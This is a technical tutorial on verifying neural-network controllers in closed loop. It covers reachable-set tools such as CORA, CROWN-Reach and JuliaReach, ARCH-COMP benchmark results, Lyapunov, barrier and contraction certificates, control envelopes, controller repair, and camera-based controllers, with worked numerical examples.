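Suppose a robot's position x relative to its target line starts between −1 and 1 metre, and the controller halves x at every step by moving the robot by u = −0.5x. After ten steps, the robot is within a millimetre of the line. A tool that handles the controller and plant separately computes that u lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Adding this to the range of x gives a new range of −1.5 to 1.5. The computed range grows by half at each step and reaches almost 58 metres on either side of the line after ten steps. It is too wide because it includes movements this controller never makes, such as steering further right when the robot is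 already 1 metre to the right.

Early methods had much the same weakness. They bounded the network with one program and passed the bounds to another that handled the plant. Manganaris and colleagues note that the computed sets were often far too large.

The shape used to store the set can also cause errors. Suppose the plant turns every state by 45 degrees per step, and the tool stores each set as an upright box. After one step, a square stands on its corner, and the smallest upright box around it is 1.41 times as wide. After eight steps, the true set is back where it began, but the computed box is 16 times as wide as the original square. This growth is called the wrapping effect, and it affects any robot that changes heading.

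### Zonotopes and Taylor models

A zonotope avoids both problems when the motion is linear. It is a centre plus a sum of arrows, called generators, each multiplied by its own factor between −1 and 1:

Z = { c + β₁g₁ + … + β_q g_q : every β between −1 and 1 }.

A tool can rotate a zonotope exactly by rotating its centre and arrows. The factors also record which quantities vary together. In the steering example, the tool writes x = β. If its bound on the network is accurate to 0.05, it writes u = −0.5β + 0.05γ, where γ is a new factor for the error. The new x is the sum, 0.5β + 0.05γ, so it lies within 0.55 metres of the line. In later steps the computed range shrinks towards 0.1 metres, because the loop shrinks old errors along with everything else. In a loop that magnifies differences, the errors would grow too.

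Each step adds new arrows, so tools occasionally merge the smallest ones, which loses a little precision. Zonotopes also have straight edges, while many reachable sets are curved. For example, robots that drive the same distance on slightly different headings end up along an arc. CORA therefore uses polynomial zonotopes, which also allow products of factors such as β₁² or β₁β₂, so they can represent curved sets.

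CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach track the plant's state with Taylor models. A Taylor model is a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval that bounds the polynomial's error. For example, cos θ is close to 1 − θ²/2, with an error of at most θ⁴/24. If the heading θ is uncertain by 0.5 radians either side of zero, the error is at most 0.003. Doubling the uncertainty to 1 radian raises the bound sixteenfold, to about 0.04.

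Raising the polynomial's degree usually reduces the error, but Xie and Alanwar show that for some functions, raising the degree of a Taylor polynomial increases the error once the set exceeds a certain width. In their example, 1/(1 + 25x²) between −1 and 1, the degree-10 Taylor enclosure is 30 million times as wide as the true range. A Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree, which fits the whole interval instead of its midpoint, gives an enclosure 1.3 times as wide as the true range. Taylor polynomials also have a width limit for the sigmoid units in many controllers. In closed-loop tests, switching from Taylor to Chebyshev polynomials turned some "unknown" verdicts into proofs. The switch makes no difference when the system's equations are polynomials. The proofs cover the system only at discrete time steps.

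### Splitting the starting set

Closed-loop tools also split the starting set, much as network verifiers split their input box. This works because the errors shrink faster than the set does.

The amount of computation again rises with the number of uncertain values. The navigation robot has two, and for one controller CROWN-Reach cut them into 40 and 16 parts, giving 640 pieces. The quadrotor has twelve values, six of them uncertain. Halving each uncertain value once gives 64 pieces, and CROWN-Reach used 1,024. Everett describes an approach that needs less computation, in which the tool runs random samples and stops cutting a piece once its computed set is about as tight as it can be, judging by the samples.

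### What the tools could prove in 2026

The ARCH-COMP report by Sasaki and colleagues is the best measure of the state of the art because the organisers ran every tool on the same hardware. The table shows how many seconds three of the four tools took for each proof. It leaves out the fourth, immrax, which assumed continuous feedback and so solved different problems.

| Problem | Controller decisions | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
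|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 50 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Unicycle | 50 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 20 | unknown | 67 | 825 |
| Quadrotor | 50 | 33 | 3,466 | unknown |
| Navigation, standard controller | 30 | 412 | 135 | not proved |
| Navigation, robust controller | 30 | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 | unknown | no result | unknown |

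No tool is best on every problem. CORA proved the quadrotor property about a hundred times faster than CROWN-Reach, but it could neither prove nor disprove the double pendulum property, which the other two tools proved. An engineer who gets "unknown" from one tool therefore has good reason to try another before changing anything else.

JuliaReach proved the quadrotor property for a reduced starting set with only a trillionth of the original volume. CORA's proof for a pole balanced on a cart also covers only part of the starting set: 40% of each starting range, or about 2.6% of the volume. That controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, so the errors can build up over 500 rounds.

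Spacecraft docking remains unsolved even though its plant is linear. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the curved speed limit in the specification, and CORA's computed set also grows excessively over the 40 seconds. The starting set probably adds to the difficulty. At its worst corner, the craft starts at a speed of 0.396 against a limit of 0.403, a margin of less than 2%. JuliaReach proved the property after halving the range of starting speeds, which leaves a margin of about half the limit.

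Progress from year to year is slow. In 2025, five tools attempted the same twelve problems (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*). Four of the tools were run again in 2026, with essentially the same verdicts. The main change was speed, with JuliaReach cutting the time for its double-pendulum proof from 40 minutes to 14.

The controllers have at most five hidden layers, twelve inputs, six outputs and about a thousand neurons. Verifiers can handle far larger networks in isolation, so the main limits on closed-loop tools for these problems are the plant's equations and the number of rounds.

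### A controller trained to be verified

The two navigation controllers, one standard and one robust, perform the same task and have the same architecture, two layers of 64 neurons. CORA could verify the standard controller only by repeatedly splitting the starting set, which took 412 seconds, but it verified the robust one in 2.3 seconds. CROWN-Reach needed to split the starting set into 640 pieces for the standard controller and 25 for the robust one. JuliaReach could verify only the robust controller.

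The difference lies in the training. *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. Ordinary reinforcement learning feeds the network one state at a time. This method surrounds each state with a small box and computes a zonotope that contains every action the network could output for that box. It then adjusts the network to increase the reward earned by the action at the centre and to shrink the zonotope. The reward term is essential because a controller that always output the same action would have the smallest possible zonotope but would be useless.

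A network trained this way reacts less to small changes in its input. Its range of actions in each round is narrower, so the reachable set grows more slowly and the tool needs fewer pieces. Wendl and colleagues report that their controllers stayed verifiable under input errors up to nine times larger than standard training allowed.

The navigation comparison involves only one pair of networks, so the factor of 180 may not carry over to other tasks. A robust controller also does not necessarily satisfy its specification. The competition's "more robust" double-pendulum controller violates its specification, which is stricter than the one the "less robust" controller satisfies. But for an engineer who has not yet trained the controller, training for verifiability looks like the easiest improvement available.

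### Collision avoidance, checked by hand

The vertical collision-avoidance problem is simple enough to check mostly by hand. It uses nine networks, one for each piece of advice the pilot may have received a second earlier. At each second, the tool must establish which advice scores highest. CROWN-Reach confirms that the same advice scores highest for every state in its set. If different states in the set could lead to different advice, a tool would have to follow each possibility.

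Take the closest start, with the other aircraft 129 feet below, and assume that the networks immediately advise the pilot to stop descending or to climb. The benchmark then lets the pilot accelerate upwards at g/4, 7g/24 or g/3, where g is 32.2 feet per second squared. If the aircraft is descending at v feet per second and the pilot chooses acceleration a, the separation after t seconds is

129 − vt + at²/2.

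The table gives the smallest value of this formula at any whole second. The specification applies at those times and requires a separation of more than 100 feet.

| Initial descent (feet per second) | Gentlest response, g/4 | Middle response, 7g/24 |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | 106 feet | 109 feet |
| 22.5 | 98 feet | 103 feet |
| 25.5 | 89 feet | 95 feet |
| 28.5 | 79 feet | 86 feet |

The formula's results match all eight verdicts from CORA and CROWN-Reach (three proofs and five refutations). The formula isn't a proof, because it takes the networks' advice as given, whereas the tools computed it.

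The calculation also shows which failures the networks could have prevented. At 25.5 feet per second, even the strongest permitted response, g/3, leaves only 99.5 feet after two seconds. No network could meet the specification from that start, so retraining would not help, and the system would have to warn the pilot earlier. At 22.5 feet per second, the outcome depends on how firmly the pilot responds. A proof that assumes the middle response is useful only if someone can show that pilots respond at least that firmly.

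The full specification also covers pilots who vary their response. With three possible responses each second, there are up to 59,049 sequences over ten seconds. Always choosing the gentlest response is not necessarily the worst case, because a different response in one second can change the advice in the next.

### Three models of one pendulum

Researchers have checked the single pendulum, which has to reach its safe range within 0.5 seconds, under three models of time.

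| Plant | Controller | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Moves continuously | Acts every 0.05 s and holds its torque | Proved by CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach |
| Moves continuously | Reacts continuously | Refuted by immrax |
| Jumps from one step to the next | Acts every 0.05 s | Violated in sampled runs |

The last row comes from *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), which replaces the equations of motion with the forward Euler approximation. This computes the next state as x + f(x, u)Δt, treating the rate of change as constant during each step.

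The controller with the delay passes and the one without it fails, even though a delay usually makes control worse. This may be because the held torque was computed when the pendulum was further from its target, so it pushes harder than an up-to-date torque would. The Euler model probably fails because it moves the pendulum through each step at the speed the pendulum had at the start of that step, so a pendulum that is speeding up arrives late.

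The model should match the real machine's hardware, and a digital controller normally samples and holds. But if changing the controller's timing by 0.05 seconds can reverse the verification result, the property holds by only a small margin, and irregular timing in the real computer might violate it. An engineer should therefore treat the sampling interval as uncertain and ask for a proof that covers its whole range.

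### Bounding the whole run at once

*Closing the Loop* (September 2026) applies the branch-and-bound method from network verification to the closed loop. Akinwande and colleagues write the run as one long calculation, with a copy of the controller and the plant for every time step. They enclose the plant's nonlinear terms between linear bounds, as a verifier does with a ReLU. Their tool, CLIPPER, can then bound a late state directly in terms of the starting state, which keeps the dependence that is lost when each step is boxed separately. It does this only where boxing every step, which takes less computation, fails.

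CLIPPER can split the set of states partway through a run as well as at the start. With the same number of pieces, this made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller on two test problems but took 15 to 25% longer.

The comparison used Euler versions of the ARCH-COMP problems. Sampling found no violation in eight of them, and the times for these eight are in seconds. OvertPoly is an earlier tool that uses mixed-integer programming.

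| Problem | CLIPPER | CORA | OvertPoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 0.5 | 60 | 12 |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 0.7 | 2.0 | 562 |
| Unicycle | 79 | 13 | 3,941 |
| Attitude control | 3.5 | inconclusive | unsupported |
| Navigation, standard controller | 865 | 265 | unsupported |
| Navigation, robust controller | 106 | 7.4 | unsupported |
| Quadrotor | inconclusive | inconclusive | unsupported |
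| Spacecraft docking | inconclusive | inconclusive | unsupported |

CLIPPER is a large advance over OvertPoly, but its lead over CORA is less certain. CORA was faster on the unicycle and both navigation problems, probably because CLIPPER stores its sets as axis-aligned boxes, which leads to the wrapping effect when the robot turns. CORA also verified the attitude control and quadrotor problems in the competition, where the plant is modeled in continuous time and CORA's own developers chose the settings. Akinwande and colleagues reused those settings where they could, but some had no equivalent in the Euler version.

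The most useful finding may be that most of the imprecision came from the plant. CLIPPER could split either neurons or states, and on these problems it always split states. Of the unicycle controller's 500 neurons, only seven had an input whose sign was uncertain during the initial pass. For controllers of this size, a better network verifier would therefore help less than better bounds on the equations of motion.

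### What to do with an "unknown"

After an "unknown" verdict, the first step is to look for a failure. Simulating from the corners of the starting set takes little computation, and the violations that JuliaReach found in the airplane and double-pendulum problems both started from the highest value in every dimension. If a simulated run breaks the property, a more precise analysis cannot prove it, and the engineer has to fix the controller or the specification.

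If no run fails, plotting the simulated runs inside the computed region shows where the two diverge. If the region spreads while the runs stay close together, this suggests that the tool is imprecise. A run that passes close to the limit suggests that the property itself has little margin, so even a precise tool may fail to prove it.

Splitting is the natural way to reduce imprecision because it changes neither the controller nor the claim. Another option, used in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), is to combine the forward calculation with a backward one, which finds the earlier states that could lead to a given set. If the states that could lead to a collision don't overlap with those the robot can reach, the robot is safe, and neither calculation has to cover the whole period.

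Shrinking the starting set also produces a proof, but of a weaker claim. JuliaReach's quadrotor proof applies only if the aircraft starts with almost no speed and within 4 millimetres of its nominal position along each axis, assuming the benchmark's units are metres. Someone would have to ensure both conditions before every flight. Splitting the original set and recording which pieces the tool verified is often better, because the operator then knows where the guarantee holds.

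Retraining a controller for verifiability can make a hard proof easy, as it did for the navigation robot. But the retrained controller is a different one, so the engineer must repeat any earlier performance tests.

The engineer can also change the claim by relaxing the limit or shortening the time window. For the docking spacecraft, a slightly higher speed limit would be easier to prove. This is legitimate if the higher speed is still safe for the docking mechanism, which should be judged by someone who doesn't need the proof to succeed. Shortening the window is riskier, because the robot may fail just after the window ends. If the robot has to remain safe for as long as it runs, no fixed window is enough, and the engineer needs a Lyapunov or barrier function instead.

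## Proving stability and safety with no time limit

Proving the navigation robot safe for six seconds took thirty rounds of calculation. Proving it safe for an hour would take 18,000, and the computed region would probably become useless long before the end. A certificate avoids this problem by using a function of the state that satisfies a condition on one step of the closed loop. If the condition holds throughout a region that the system cannot leave, it holds at every later step, so a verifier only has to check one step.

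### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function V gives every state a number, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. Engineers often compare it to energy. If g(x) is the state that follows x under the controller, the condition is

V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) for every x in S,

where κ is the fraction by which V must fall at each step. The set S has to be forward invariant, meaning that every state in S leads to another state in S. The condition then applies again at the next step, and after k steps V is at most (1 − κ)^k times its starting value. This shrinks to zero, so the system converges to the target from anywhere in S. S is therefore part of the region of attraction, the set of all starting states from which the system converges.

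For a plant that moves continuously, the condition limits the rate at which V changes along the motion:

∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≤ −κV(x).

To get a forward invariant set, engineers usually pick a level ρ and let S be the states in a box B where V(x) < ρ. As long as V only falls, it cannot climb back to ρ. But S usually has curved edges, and α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes. Li and colleagues therefore turn the claim "if V(x) < ρ, then V falls and the next state is in B" into an "or" statement over the whole box:

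V(x) ≥ ρ, or [V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) is in B], for every x in B.

g(x) must stay in B because the condition has been checked only inside that box. A learned V might also be low outside it, so a step that leaves the box could lower V without putting the state on its way to the target.

The proof is hardest close to the target, where both sides of the inequality shrink to zero and even a slightly loose bound can make the proof fail. Li and colleagues allow a small tolerance there or, in continuous time, leave out a small region around the target and prove that every run enters it. A separate argument can cover the area near the target. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) trains a controller to hold a levitated iron ball at a set height, and combines a solver's proof for the wider region with a check of the linearised equations near the target. The eigenvalues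 of those equations all have negative real parts, so small deviations die out.

### A worked example

Take a plant with one number as its state, where the next state is 1.5x + u. Left alone, x grows by half at every step. The controller is u = −clip(x, −1, 1), which pushes back by x but never by more than 1, like a motor with limited force. A network with two ReLU neurons computes it exactly:

u = 1 − ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(x − 1).

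When x is between −1 and 1, the next state is 0.5x. When x is above 1, it is 1.5x − 1, and when x is below −1, it is 1.5x + 1. A system that starts at 2 stays there, and one that starts above 2 moves away forever. The true region of attraction is |x| < 2.

Now let V(x) = x², with a required fall of at least 10% per step and the box [−2, 2]. Between −1 and 1, V falls by 75% per step, which meets the requirement. Above 1, the condition is (1.5x − 1)² ≤ 0.9x². Taking square roots gives 1.5x − 1 ≤ 0.949x, so x can be at most about 1.81. The corresponding level of V is ρ ≈ 3.29.

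Two points show how the "or" works. From x = 1.5 the next state is 1.25, and V falls from 2.25 to 1.56, which is below the limit of 2.03. From x = 1.9 the next state is 1.85, and V falls from 3.61 to only 3.42, which is above the limit of 3.25. The statement still holds there because V(x) is above ρ, which satisfies the other side of the "or". If the verifier had to prove the required fall over the whole box, the proof would fail at x = 1.9.

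The states between 1.81 and 2 do converge, but too slowly to meet the 10% requirement. Lowering the requirement to 1% extends the certified region to 1.98 but gives a weaker guarantee. From a start at 1.8, x actually comes within 0.01 of the target in 11 steps. The 10% certificate guarantees this only after 99 steps, and the 1% certificate only after 1,034.

### The same controller with a heavier load

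Suppose a heavier load changes the factor from 1.5 to 1.6. The table follows a start at 1.75, which is inside the certified region.

| Step | Factor 1.5 | Factor 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 1.63 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 1.88 |
| 3 | 1.16 | 2.01 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 2.21 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 2.54 |

With the heavier load, x grows by 0.6x per step before the controller acts. When x is above 1.67, this growth exceeds the controller's largest push, so the system diverges. The original proof is still correct, but it applies to the plant with the original load.

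A certificate that allows for disturbances may not help either. Li and colleagues' version allows a disturbance to raise V by up to ν per step, provided ν is at most κρ, the amount by which V falls at the edge of S. In the example, the system stays within |x| ≤ 1.8 despite pushes of up to 0.1 in either direction, because from 1.8 it moves to 1.7, plus a push of at most 0.1. But the heavier load acts like an extra push of 0.1x, which is 0.175 at x = 1.75 and so exceeds the 0.1 limit.

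The better approach is to include the load in the claim by treating the factor as another input, anywhere from 1.5 to 1.6. The verifier then has to prove the condition for every combination of state and factor. The certified region shrinks to |x| ≤ 1.53, but the proof now holds for every load in the range, even if the load changes during the run. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) trains for this directly by searching for counterexamples over states and plant parameters together. Its controller and Lyapunov function depend on the parameters, which is useful if the robot can measure its load. An engineer still has to know the range beforehand.

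### Barrier functions

Some systems have no single target, and the only requirement is to stay out of trouble. A barrier function h is zero or positive in a safe set and negative outside it. The condition is

∇h(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≥ −αh(x) wherever h(x) ≥ 0,

for some positive number α. At the edge of the set h is zero, so the condition forbids any further decrease. Further inside, h may fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. It never drops below h(0)e^(−αt), which is never negative, however long the system runs. The version for the verifier is again an "or" over a box: the condition holds, or h(x) < 0.

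For a car driving towards a wall, h must account for speed as well as distance, because a car can be far from the wall and still be going too fast to stop. If the brakes can decelerate the car at 5 metres per second squared, stopping from speed v takes v²/10 metres, so h = d − v²/10 is a better choice than the distance d alone. At 10 metres per second the car needs 10 metres to stop, and at 12 it needs 14.4.

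A *control* barrier function requires only that some available action satisfies the condition, so it shows that a safe action exists but not that the network chooses it. A later section covers the use of these functions as filters on a running controller.

Many tasks, like the navigation problem, need progress as well as safety. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, describe certificates that combine the two kinds of function to prove that a spacecraft reaches its goal without entering an unsafe state.

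### Contraction

Contraction compares two runs of the same system. If the loop is contracting, the distance between them shrinks at a rate of at least c:

d(x(t), x′(t)) ≤ e^(−ct) d(x(0), x′(0)).

A verifier cannot check every pair of runs, so it checks a condition at each state:

MJ + JᵀM + Ṁ + 2cM ⪯ 0.

Here J is the matrix of derivatives of the closed-loop equations, M(x) is a matrix that defines how to measure distance near x, and Ṁ is its rate of change along the motion. The symbol ⪯ 0 means the matrix on the left has no positive eigenvalue. The condition requires every tiny gap between neighbouring runs to shrink. Larger gaps then shrink too, because they are made up of tiny ones.

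Contraction can be harder to satisfy than a Lyapunov condition. In the worked example, trajectories starting at 1.5 and 1.6 both converge, but after one step they are at 1.25 and 1.40, so the gap between them initially grows from 0.1 to 0.15. The loop is therefore not contracting there under ordinary distance, although it might be under a different metric M.

This lets one certificate cover many targets. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, use it to make a drone follow any path it is physically able to fly. For a planned state x′ and planned action u′, the controller outputs π(x) − π(x′) + u′, which needs only two passes through the network. They trained the controller and M together for a quadrotor with ten state variables, and obtained a verified ten-dimensional region in under ten minutes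 of training, excluding compile time.

Part of that speed comes from a theorem about matrices. Bound propagation gives a range for each of the 100 entries of a 10 × 10 matrix, and checking every combination of extremes would take 2¹⁰⁰ tests. The theorem reduces this to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, though the number still doubles with each extra state variable. The guarantee also lasts only while both runs stay inside the contraction region. That region need not be forward invariant, so showing that they stay inside requires a separate proof.

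### Training the controller and certificate together

In the worked example, x² was a guess that happened to work. For a real robot, engineers usually train a second network to serve as V or h, often at the same time as the controller. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) credits 2019 work by Ya-Chien Chang and colleagues with popularising this approach. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) points out that a trained certificate is only an approximation, so it guarantees nothing until it has been verified.

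Counterexample-guided synthesis alternates between training and checking. The trainer adjusts both networks until the condition holds at a sample of states. A verifier then searches for a state where the condition fails, the trainer adds that state to the sample, and the cycle repeats until the verifier finds a proof. In the worked example, suppose the trainer sets ρ = 3.61, which would certify |x| < 1.9. The verifier might return x = 1.85, where V falls by only 8%. The trainer could normally adjust the controller, but here the controller's output is already at its limit, so the trainer has to change V, ρ or κ.

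Li and colleagues note that this method often needs a carefully chosen starting point and can produce networks that are hard to verify. A single counterexample also gives little information about the states around it. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) therefore uses whole regions of failure for training. On its benchmarks, this produced larger certified regions in less time and succeeded on complex tasks where training on single points failed. The researchers also tested one verified certificate in a real vehicle, where it helped the vehicle avoid obstacles safely.

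The choice of checker limits the size of the networks that can be verified. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) notes that most methods for controllers with learned barriers assume a fully known plant and rely heavily on satisfiability solvers, which scale poorly to deep networks. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses mixed-integer programming instead and enlarges the certified region in stages.

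Certified training uses the verifier's bounds during training. The trainer divides the region into boxes and computes, for each box, a guaranteed lower bound on the margin by which the condition holds. It then adjusts the networks to raise every negative bound above zero, and splits any box where this does not work. The trainer can compute how each weight affects the linear bounds because they consist of sums and products. Li and colleagues report that, for a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, a model from certified training was five times faster to verify than one from counterexample-guided synthesis.

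*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) drops the separate verification step. Its training loss covers all the barrier conditions over whole sets of states, so a loss of zero proves that the conditions hold. The method did better than earlier ones on most benchmarks, especially those with many state variables. An independent check still matters, because one bug in the training code could invalidate both the certificate and its proof.

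When disturbances are random, the guarantee has to be weaker and is given as a probability. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trained controllers and certificates for four noisy systems, each with a guaranteed probability of at least 95% of reaching the goal without entering an unsafe state. When the task was only to certify a given system, its method found valid certificates in three to five dimensions on a problem where an earlier method found none.

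These results are impressive for systems of their size, but the systems are small. The iron ball has three state variables, and the largest quadrotor model has ten. The certified region may also be much smaller than the true one. The iron-ball study found this when it compared the set where V decreases with the set it could guarantee.

### Proving an envelope instead of the network

The logic-based approach verifies the physics and the network separately. An engineer first writes a control envelope, which specifies the acceptable actions in each state. A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, then confirms that any controller that stays within the envelope is safe forever. Finally, a network verifier shows that the network stays within it. Mitsch explains in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* that including the network in the first proof would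 usually make the analysis infeasible.

Suppose the car from the barrier example can accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared and its controller acts every 0.1 seconds. At 10 metres per second, the worst choice is to accelerate fully. The car then covers 1.01 metres before the controller acts again and reaches 10.2 metres per second. It needs another 10.40 metres to stop. An envelope for this car can therefore permit any action when the wall is at least 11.42 metres away and must require full braking when it is closer. The same reasoning gives a threshold for every speed. The proof about the car doesn't involve the network, so the engineer can retrain the controller as often as necessary without repeating it.

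Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, call their version of this method VerSAILLE. The thresholds in an envelope are often curved functions of the state, but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions, so they built a second tool, Mosaic, to handle the curved ones. They applied both to vertical collision avoidance, where the competition's fixed-time tools cover ten seconds. They proved the networks safe for unlimited time in some scenarios. In others the networks were unsafe, and the tool listed every region of counterexamples, so an engineer can see exactly where a backup controller has to take over.

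Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, applied the same division of work to medicine. Their network chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high. It has five inputs and two hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons. If c is the present concentration, the network must satisfy

c + (peak concentration from the proposed dose) ≤ C_safe.

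They proved in the proof assistant Rocq that this is enough, reasoning dose by dose. The interval between doses must be at least as long as a dose takes to peak, so by the time of the next dose, the concentration from earlier doses can only fall. If that concentration is below the limit and the new dose cannot push it over, it stays below the limit until the dose after that. Marabou, the network verifier, then checks the inequality for every patient state in the stated ranges.

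Most of the weak points are in how the parts connect. Rocq accepts Marabou's answer as an axiom without checking it, so a bug in Marabou could invalidate the whole proof, and Marabou has had such bugs. The theorem's total counts only the recorded doses and omits what remains of any drug already in the blood at the start, though the same argument could probably cover it. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well the network treats patients, and a network that gave almost no drug would also pass verification.

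### When no certificate turns up

A failed search for a certificate, like an "unknown" verdict, does not show that the controller is unsafe. In the worked example, with V = x² and a required 10% fall in V, no choice of ρ certifies a start at 1.9, yet the system converges from there. The easiest remedy is to use a smaller region or require a slower fall.

Another approach is to let V rise briefly, provided that it falls over several steps. Mandal and colleagues used one such method, k-induction, to prove that a spacecraft eventually reaches its docking region. To make verification easier, they also cut the hidden layers from 256 neurons to 20 and trained for starts within 5 metres instead of 150.

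If the controller really is at fault, blocking its last action before a crash may not help, because an action much earlier may have made the crash unavoidable. Retraining can remove one fault and introduce others. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) proposes ReachECO, a method that changes the controller only where the proof requires it.

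ReachECO computes the reachable set forward in time until some part of it could become unsafe, then searches for a different action that would keep that part safe. If it finds none, it goes back one control period and searches again, this time looking one period further ahead. Repairs for different failures can require different actions in the same situation, so a constraint solver looks for one set of actions that satisfies them all and stays close to the original controller. ReachECO then resumes the reachability analysis from the earliest step that the change affects.

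The method can also prove safety for unlimited time. If every state the system could be in at one step already lies in the set from the step before, all later states will lie in that set too. In the worked example, starting states between −1.8 and 1.8 lead to states between −1.7 and 1.7, so one round is enough.

| Problem | State variables | Time to repair and prove | Controller cells changed |
|---|---|---|---|
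| Cruise control, five controllers | 2 | 19 s on average | 13% on average |
| Spacecraft docking, three controllers | 4 | 15 to 65 minutes | 0, 5 and 3,309 |
| Car avoiding two obstacles | 4 | 42 s | 39 |

A cell is a small box of states in which the controller always takes the same action. The docking controller with 3,309 changed cells has more than 300 million cells in total. Before the repair, 24% of its simulated runs from the starting set were unsafe. The car had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, but the analysis found a possible failure after three steps. Simulated runs almost never visit some of the changed cells, so these cells may contain rare failures, or the analysis may have been imprecise.

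Knowing which states inevitably lead to failure makes repair much faster. For cruise control with starting distances up to 30, repair took 163 seconds without this information and 3 seconds with an exact description of the states from which a collision is unavoidable. For distances up to 100, the exact description cut the repair time to 2 seconds and the share of cells whose action changed to 8%. Retraining the same controllers on the failures took 25 seconds and changed the action in 97% of cells.

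The main limitation is the type of controller. Kresse and colleagues tested ReachECO on controllers made of lookup tables, which take one fixed action in each cell. An ordinary network's output varies continuously, so a user would have to train a controller of the right kind from the start. Their docking result therefore doesn't settle the competition's docking problem, which uses a different controller. The search also takes a lot of computation when the choice that leads to a failure comes many steps before it.

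### Compared with fixed-time analysis

| Method | What the engineer supplies | What makes it expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time analysis | A starting set and a time limit | Many control periods, or a wide starting set |
| Lyapunov, barrier or contraction certificate | A certificate, usually a second trained network | Many state variables |
| Control envelope | A proof about the plant | Expert time, and curved conditions on the network |

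Mitsch argues that fixed-time proofs cover at most a few seconds in practice, so they give little assurance about a flight of several hours. That estimate is now somewhat too pessimistic, since Kresse and colleagues followed the docking spacecraft for more than 850 steps. But their controllers were designed to make that possible, and for ordinary networks the errors still build up. Mandal and colleagues tried several reachability methods on their docking problem, and all of them failed, while k-induction and a certificate succeeded.

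Certificates have no time limit, but they also require the verifier to cover the whole region S in every dimension, including states that the robot would never reach from its actual starting set. A fixed-time tool needs to split only the values that are uncertain at the start, and it can also prove a deadline exactly. In the worked example, the Lyapunov certificate gave an upper bound of 99 steps for something that took 11.

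As with the pendulum, what a certificate guarantees depends on how the model treats time. A certificate for a discrete-time model covers only the moments when the controller acts, and one for a continuous-time model usually assumes that the controller reacts without delay.

For many robots, the sensible choice is to use both fixed-time analysis and a Lyapunov certificate. The analysis can show that the navigation robot goes round the obstacle and is in its goal at six seconds. If the final computed region lies inside the set S of a Lyapunov function for the goal, the certificate guarantees the robot's behaviour from then on.

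## Dealing with cameras, very large policies and inaccurate models

The proofs so far assume that the controller receives a few exact numbers, such as position and speed, and that the equations of motion are correct. A robot that steers by camera receives thousands of brightness values instead, and the equations for a real machine are always slightly wrong. The newest robot policies are also far too large for the tools that produced those proofs.

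### No formula for "looks like a runway"

If a controller receives its position directly, an engineer can write "within 10 metres of the centre line" as a range of numbers. If its only input is a camera image, verification requires the set of all images the camera could take from those positions. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) gives the example of recognising a car 5 metres ahead. The image also depends on that car's appearance, the weather and everything else on the road, and nobody knows a formula for the whole set.

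Network verifiers usually work with a box around one picture, in which each pixel may change by a fixed amount. Suppose a black picture, 8 pixels high, has a white vertical line one pixel wide. If the camera turns slightly and the line moves over by one column, 8 pixels go from white to black and 8 from black to white. A box that contains both pictures must let all 16 pixels take any value from black to white. Even if each of those pixels is either fully black or fully white, the box contains 65,536 pictures, and only two of them show the line correctly. The others show broken lines, two lines or no line, and no controller could follow the line in all of them. A controller is much easier to verify on a box that allows only a 2% change in brightness, but that box leaves out the shifted picture.

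Fog causes similar trouble. Uniform fog of strength f turns a pixel value v into (1 − f)v + fg, where g is the grey of the fog. At f = 0.5 most pixels change a lot, so the box would have to be enormous. But the foggy versions of a picture differ only in f, so a verifier could take f as its input instead. The formula simplifies real fog, which hides distant objects more than near ones.

### Computing the picture from the pose

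In a simple enough scene, the verifier can calculate how each pixel depends on the state. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) does this for the standard simulated tasks of balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a pendulum, and controlling a two-link arm. The method splits the picture into its moving parts. In the arm, the upper link rotates about a fixed point, and the lower link rotates about the end of the upper one. For a range of joint angles, the method bounds each pixel's value above and below by linear functions of those angles. It then combines the parts into one picture and passes the bounds through the controller and the plant.

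The pixels stay connected because they all depend on the same angles, so the bounds exclude most of the impossible pictures that a box would include. The method gave useful reachable sets several steps ahead from colour pictures of 100 by 100 pixels. The bounds loosened over successive steps, and bounding the arm's picture took 26 seconds.

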